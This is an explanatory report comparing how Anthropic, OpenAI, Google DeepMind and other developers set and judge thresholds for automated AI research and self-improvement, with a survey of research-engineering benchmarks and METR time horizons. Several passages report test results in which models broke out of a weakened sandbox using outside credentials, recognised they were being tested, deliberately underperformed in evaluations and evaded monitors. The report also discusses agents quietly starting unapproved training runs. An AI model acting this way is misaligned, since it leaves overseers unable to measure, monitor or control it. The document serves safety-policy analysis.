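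In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the abandoned commitment alongside $500 billion in compute deals and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei answered with costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The decisions are some evidence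 that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but neither example limits how far it automates its own research.

Amodei has also urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", in a September essay quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His call is consistent with the view that only a joint slowdown would help, but it doesn't address Calvin's point about Anthropic's own spending on faster AI research.

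### The current definition

Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, a model can cross the threshold by replacing Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The company can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must be a plausible main cause, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

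The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. If capabilities normally grew by the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in effective compute each year, the threshold would be about an 81-fold increase in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity may fall well short of this, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

Anthropic also specified that its acceleration test does not count AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have halved because ideas were getting harder to find, and AI restored it to the old pace, the trend might continue at the same rate. This exclusion is reasonable for a warning about runaway growth. However, agents could be doing most of the research at such a company, with all the access this requires, and the company would remain below the threshold until they could replace the whole staff.

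### How Anthropic judged its models

Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, although the threshold did not require one. Later that month, its first Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report's reasoning did not adequately support this conclusion.

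In the June system card for Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers and found that its abilities followed the expected trend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with less conviction, because the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. The company acknowledged that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, but did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

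With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on the trend across models. It combines many benchmark scores into one number, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares how fast that number rises before and after a given date. If the index rose at 10 points per year before that date and 19 points per year after it, progress would have accelerated 1.9-fold. This method works even when no single test is hard enough, but its result depends on which models and benchmarks go into the index. The index also barely reflects abilities that benchmarks measure badly, such as research taste.

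Successive estimates rose toward 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites figures of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one. The estimate was 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released on November 9. Anthropic concluded that using the model did not double the company's research progress and that the model had not reached the threshold.

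Mowshowitz objects to this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He points out that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The objection is strong, and it would have been stronger under the 2025 policy, whose burden of proof would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed given this estimate. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic "determine" whether the threshold has been met, and it does not state a level of confidence.

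METR had reached a similar estimate after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It put the index's growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an "early warning threshold".

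Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it.

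The day after it released the 5.2 models, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all, in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to the explanation Mowshowitz quotes, the policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

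The consequences are milder than they would have been in 2025. AI R&D-5 called for security against state attackers before Anthropic trained or deployed a model at that level. The two thresholds measure progress differently, though, so the same acceleration might not have crossed both. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its roadmap and explain in its Risk Reports how far its protections fall short of its own recommendations. It is unclear whether external review is mandatory, because that requirement applies when a model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models that did not yet exist.

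### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic assesses misalignment risk separately from the speed of research. In August it raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

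Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

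An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 than before and conceded that this weakened several of its claims, but judged the remaining evidence sufficient. Anthropic again rated the risk as low.

The newest behavioral evidence comes from more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the 5.2 models' outputs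 than in those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict. The drop in sandbox escapes could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

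## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's highest threshold for automated research at five times the pace of 2024, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI first published the framework, its frontier safety policy, in December 2023 and last updated it on April 15, 2025.

The 2025 update made AI self-improvement one of three "Tracked Categories", the dangerous abilities that OpenAI measures before major releases. The other two are biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category called Model Autonomy because a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" of AI could itself cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another part of the old category, a model's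 ability to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources, became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI therefore measures something close to an agent's ability to train a better successor, but not its ability to quietly acquire compute.

### High and Critical self-improvement

A model reaches the High level when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The fixed year is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the tools its staff already had, many modest improvements could add up to a very large one without any single model reaching the threshold.

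OpenAI's Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which it equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" (the leading indicator) or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (the lagging indicator).

OpenAI requires any High model to have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. For self-improvement, it specifies only the security controls. High cybersecurity models need more, including safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The lack of such a requirement for self-improvement is odd, because a model that accelerates AI research would do its most consequential work inside OpenAI. The gap may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI lists a report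 on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a High model can also carry out long plans without direction.

Such a report would resemble Anthropic's affirmative case. One argument OpenAI suggests for the report is that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm, but a High rating for self-improvement doesn't clearly require OpenAI to restrict that access.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also cover the rest of the model's development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The standard did not exist in April 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities.

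OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compare the results with scores chosen in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can order deeper study. The group weighs the results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The process also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability.

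### How much progress fits into "several months"

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. It says a fivefold speedup would shorten such a step to "just 4 weeks", which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six months, or 26 weeks, OpenAI could complete six such steps and half of a seventh before the lagging indicator was met.

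In May 2026, a post titled *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that this would be far too late. It put the delay at about three years of progress, assuming that "several" means six months and that the pace stops rising once it reaches five times the 2024 rate. The main part of the sum is

$$5 \times \frac{6}{12} = 2.5 \text{ years of progress at the 2024 pace}$$

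The other half-year can come from the period when the pace rises from normal to fivefold. If the pace rose steadily over two months, it would average three times the 2024 rate and contribute $3 \times 2/12 = 0.5$ years.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the fivefold pace lasts three months, the first figure falls to 1.25 years. If the pace climbs gradually over a full year, the climb alone would add three years of progress. Assuming that the pace levels off at five times the 2024 rate is generous to OpenAI, as noted in the post. If it doubled to ten times that rate after three months, six months in total would bring 3.75 years of progress.

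Two other considerations make the delay look smaller. Half a year of that progress would have happened in six months anyway, so the acceleration adds about two years. The progress is also measured in years at 2024's speed. For a developer already moving twice as fast, 2.5 of those years equal 15 months at its current pace.

The post also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The two thresholds are closer than they appear, because if Anthropic observed a doubling for a full year, two years' worth of progress at the old pace would already have happened. But a company that settled at three times its old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold and never meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic can also act on acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed.

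OpenAI also has some room to act early. It requires additional safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and it promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. "Sustainably" could also mean at a pace that looks able to last, which someone could judge before the months had passed. The three-year delay therefore applies if OpenAI waits for the lagging indicator and ignores every other sign.

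The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but the post dismisses it because it applies only once a model does AI research better than the best human researchers. For unauthorized self-improvement, this objection is the stronger half of the post's argument, because an agent doesn't need superhuman ability to fine-tune a copy of itself.

### Whether anyone could measure it

Even a well-placed threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare generations, or say how many months count as several. The post adds that the leading indicator has no test.

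The best available data on algorithmic progress are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the post, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate is 4.5 to 14.3 months, and progress in later stages of training is even harder to measure. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration in algorithmic progress might be within the measurement error.

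That goes slightly too far. Suppose a company estimated the pace before and after a speedup, each time with the same relative uncertainty as Epoch's figure and with independent errors. The ratio of the two estimates would be uncertain by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\sqrt{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{14.3}{4.5}\right) \approx 2.3$$

in either direction. A measured speedup of five could then be anything from about 2.2 to 11. The company could be confident that progress had accelerated, but not that it had accelerated fivefold instead of threefold. A few months of data would normally give a noisier result than a trend over years. On the other hand, OpenAI has detailed records of its own training runs, which should be better evidence than outsiders have.

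The model must also cause the improvement, so OpenAI would have to separate the model's contribution from that of new data centers or better human ideas. Because the threshold uses calendar time, pausing training for safety reasons would delay the next generation and lower the measured acceleration, even if OpenAI's agents were working faster than before.

The post proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes 50% of the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts, though the post describes the number as somewhat arbitrary. The limit would be much easier to check than a generational improvement, but it measures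 ability on test tasks rather than the speed of research at OpenAI. A company could therefore pass the limit when its research has barely accelerated, or see its research accelerate sharply before reaching it.

### Who checks, and what a rival can change

The same post objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. Biology had two, including the US government's AI testing center, and cybersecurity had three, including that center and its British counterpart. The framework calls for outside evaluators only when OpenAI considers deeper testing warranted and such testing is "available and feasible".

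Outside evaluation is harder in this category because the High threshold concerns OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI holds the relevant data. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that an outsider can do this work if a company allows it, though the public may not see the evidence.

The remaining criticism concerns competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, which the post calls an "escape hatch". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must meet three conditions:

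- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without disclosing it. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition is met, and the third requires only that its safeguards be slightly stronger than the careless rival's.

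The reasoning behind the clause also applies better to some dangers than others. If a competitor already sells a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, OpenAI's refusal to provide the same help prevents fewer attacks. But if OpenAI's agents might start training runs on its own cluster, a rival's weak safeguards don't make those agents safer. The case for relaxing safeguards in that case would have to rest on Anthropic's argument about competition.

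### OpenAI's response and the cybersecurity precedent

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the post directly, but some of its later statements address the same issues. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki "strongly" expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. Pachocki suggested that voluntary policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's could eventually become widely mandated standards, with a role for third-party auditors, governments or international bodies. He thereby concedes much of the case against self-certification, but as a proposal for the industry and not a change to OpenAI's own rules. He also acknowledged that it is getting harder to determine exactly how capable a model is.

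OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". It added that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The statement covers only "fully autonomous" self-improvement, so it leaves out research that AI accelerates while people still direct it.

The best evidence of how OpenAI would treat a Critical finding comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused some of its work as a result. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

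This weakens the criticism that OpenAI would wait for proof, because it acted when it could not rule out the danger. But the release came only about a month after the first warning. A halt under the framework can therefore be short, and OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough to end it. A cyber finding is also easier to act on quickly, because testers can check whether a model finds and exploits a security flaw, while a sustained acceleration in research takes months to show.

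### How OpenAI rated its newest models

In December 2025, OpenAI used four tests of self-improvement on GPT-5.2: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. By July 2026, none of its models had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in that family below High in this category, but at High in the other two.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was evidently also below High. In November OpenAI rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High and called it the first model it was deploying externally to reach that level, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below High. OpenAI's statement covers only externally deployed models, so an unreleased model may have reached High earlier. One candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it needed more time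 to meet the company's safety standards.

A rating below High is less reliable than a rating of High, because a model can hide an ability in a test but can't fake one it lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. This result came from adversarial tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors, so it is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra concealed its research ability. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model may be underperforming on purpose, the company should use a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI has since found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes when it is being tested. In some tests, the model is also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

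OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also supports the complaint about measurement. It has separate sections on evaluations for Critical capability in biology and in cybersecurity, while the equivalent section for self-improvement covers only High. The self-improvement results may well show that a model has become a very good assistant, but they offer no obvious way to tell how close it is to fully automating research.

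The High rating for self-improvement probably changed little in practice, because OpenAI had already rated Astra models Critical in cybersecurity, which requires much stronger protection. The safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included encrypted copies of the model, alignment tests it had to pass before internal use, and monitoring of all its tool use, with staff on call who could stop a job. These measures would also hinder an unauthorized training run. But OpenAI adopted them mostly because the model was good at hacking, and a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would not have triggered them.

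Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for acknowledging the High rating instead of dodging it. He accepts that the heightened monitoring and alignment checks have some value, but does not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

### The revision that has not appeared

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical cyber threshold.

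No revised framework had appeared by early December. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached one on September 1, while the revision was still under way. The November ratings still used the old High and Critical levels, so the fivefold indicator remains in place, with all its ambiguities.

OpenAI's practices have moved ahead of its written policy. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The review before internal deployment is especially relevant to unauthorized self-improvement, because that is when an agent starts doing practical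 work for employees. However, OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. The blog post also doesn't replace the thresholds, and a company can change a practice more easily than a published rule.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The new policy partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

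The newer document applies to less extreme harm, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It includes a category for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI names self-improvement as one possible cause and grades models in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert ability. It deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
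- **Tier 2:** Its impact is broadly that of an expert doing long, complex work, and it can reliably evade several methods of detection.
- **Tier 3:** It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This describes self-improvement through acquiring more compute, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold. The tiers also consider skill and stealth together, which is a better guide to the danger than research speed, because a research agent that can hide a training run is more worrying than a slightly stronger one that human or automated monitors can follow closely.

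GPT-6 Astra shows how hard the boundaries would be to apply. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could "sometimes" evade the company's internal monitors. Tier 2 requires reliable evasion, but OpenAI doesn't specify what success rate counts as reliable. The company describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

The document applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. That description would seem to cover an agent that conceals an unapproved run, but it might not cover one that openly starts such a run because nobody prohibited it.

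If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI must not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk, but no tier has a fixed set of safeguards comparable to the halt at Critical. The document lists standing protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access. It commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year. The company must bring major changes before the board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

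### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company sets these levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities each one requires. The levels cover misuse, misalignment, and machine-learning research and development.

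Google DeepMind's research levels concern models that could accelerate AI development "to potentially destabilizing levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the framework's third version in September 2025, describes two dangers at these levels. People could misuse such a model, or the model could take "undirected action", meaning it acts without being told to. The second danger is greater because companies are likely to integrate these models into AI development and deployment. This explanation is closer to describing unauthorized self-improvement than OpenAI's reasons for its High and Critical levels, which mainly concern speed.

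Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant capability level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed explanation of how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The third version of its framework extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models at the advanced machine-learning research levels. Google would therefore need a safety case to have thousands of such agents work on its next model, even if no customer used them.

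On paper, Google DeepMind's rule is stronger for internal use than OpenAI's High level, which requires only security controls for self-improvement specifically. Its weakness is that it covers only "large-scale" use. A dozen agents with broad credentials might not qualify, though one of them could start an unapproved fine-tuning run. A safety case also depends on the judgment of its reviewers, and Google DeepMind reviews its own, so the objection about self-certification applies here too.

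METR found that the framework also provides for the security of model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting both deployment and development. Google DeepMind applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level.

Version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. These are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. Such a level would be valuable for automated research because a company needs time to build monitoring and access controls before it depends on its agents.

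### Other developers

METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Six listed automated AI research as a danger: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a company that develops coding models. The policies of Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver and the Emirati company G42 did not. xAI and Naver covered loss of control, which overlaps with this danger, but a developer could meet a general rule on loss of control without measuring how much of its research is automated.

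Microsoft includes AI research in a category called advanced autonomy and rates a model's ability from low to critical using qualitative descriptions. Amazon has a threshold for automated research, and its development team must apply "appropriate safeguards" if a model crosses it. METR found conditions for halting development in five of the six policies that cover automated research, but Amazon's has conditions only for halting deployment. This omission is significant because an agent can improve itself or a successor before anyone deploys it to customers.

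xAI's omission appears to have continued into 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses dangerous capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation. It has no equivalent assessment for AI research, although the model can run as a team of agents.

Meta promises in its policy to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk that the company cannot mitigate. But the policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that fully automated Meta's research would not trigger the promise by doing so.

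| Developer | What it measures | What triggers action | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of AI progress; ability to replace research staff | AI doubles the pace, or can replace the whole staff at no more than five times the cost | Work toward public safety goals; an explanation of any gaps in protection | Chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the Risk Report |
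| OpenAI | Impact on its researchers; time between model generations | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: superhuman researcher or fivefold pace | High: security controls. Critical: halt until adequate safeguards exist | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to accelerate AI research to destabilizing levels | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Safety case before release and, at advanced levels, before large internal deployments | The company |
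| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Qualitative rating from low to critical | Rating guides safeguards and deployment | The company |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Model crosses a critical threshold | Development team applies safeguards | The company |
| xAI | Loss of control, but not AI research separately | No threshold for AI research | No specific measures for AI research | Not applicable |

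## Tests of automated machine-learning engineering

To judge whether a model has reached one of these thresholds, a developer has to measure how well it does the work that improves models. In most tests of this ability, an agent gets a machine-learning problem, a computer with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train models) and a time limit, and a program scores the result. Human experts also try the problem, so that the agent's score can be compared with theirs.

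### RE-Bench

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven research-engineering problems called environments. In each environment, the agent starts from a poor solution and tries to improve it.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | Make the script run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| GPU code | Write fast low-level code for computing running totals | Running time |
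| Damaged model | Repair a language model whose internal table of word representations is scrambled | Prediction error |
| Scaling experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the prediction |
| Restricted design | Build a language model without some standard operations, such as division | Prediction error |
| Chatbot | Fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions | Win rate, with another model as judge |
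| Programming contest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems | Share of problems solved |

The chatbot environment requires the agent to do a small fine-tuning run, and the programming environment requires it to design a scaffold. An agent that does well at both has some of the skills it would need to change itself.

METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most experts could "make progress" in that time. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution that METR had prepared.

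The raw scores come in different units, such as seconds and percentages, so RE-Bench converts each raw score $s$ to a common scale:

$$y = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1. For running times, $s$ is the logarithm of the time, so that every halving counts equally. Suppose the fine-tuning script takes 300 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution. An agent that cuts the time to 173 seconds scores

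$$\frac{\ln 173 - \ln 300}{\ln 100 - \ln 300} \approx 0.5$$

and an agent that cuts it to 60 seconds scores about 1.5. Averages across environments need some care. Seven scores of 0.25 and a single 1.75 with six zeros have the same average, but the second agent is brilliant at one thing and useless at the rest.

In 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when time was short, but the experts did better with more time. With two hours per environment, the best agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

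The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results while the experts were still reading the code. However, they gained much less from additional hours than the experts did. A person who has spent six hours on a problem knows what failed and why, while the agents of 2024 did best with many short attempts, each made from scratch. A developer that ended the test after two hours would have concluded that agents had overtaken its engineers, although real research projects last for months.

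### Kaggle competitions and published papers

OpenAI developed two of the tests it used on GPT-5.2, MLE-bench and PaperBench.

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Its main advantage is that each competition's leaderboard lets researchers compare a model's score with those of human entrants. When OpenAI published the test in October 2024, o1-preview reached at least the level of a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The test's weakness is that the competitions are old and public, so a model's training data may include winning solutions.

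PaperBench, from April 2025, is closer to research. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results without the original code. OpenAI and the papers' authors broke 20 papers down into 8,316 requirements that a model can grade one by one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, met an average of 21% of them, weighted by importance. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

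Those first results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because scores on such tests can rise quickly. CORE-Bench, a related test, also involves reproducing published results but supplies the code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems had a success rate of about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated it 15 months later.

Newer tests involve either harder engineering or more realistic work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two whose tasks resemble the work an agent would do on a successor. In PostTrainBench, the agent has a fixed amount of time to improve small language models by further training. In MLS-Bench, it has to devise improvements to machine-learning methods, and a program compares the results with those of human experts. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) extends paper-reproduction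 tests to other sciences. *ARE-bench* (November 2026) draws its problems from researchers' real sessions and workspaces.

### Time horizons

Scores on different tests can't be compared, and each test is useful for a few years at most. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, in human working time, at a 50% success rate unless stated otherwise.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including those in RE-Bench, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In its simplest form,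 the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. For a model with a 10-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 23% chance on a 40-hour task. This is a realistic slope: *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

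A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 10 hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The current figure

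METR's original paper found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it then grew faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure a longer one.

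In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

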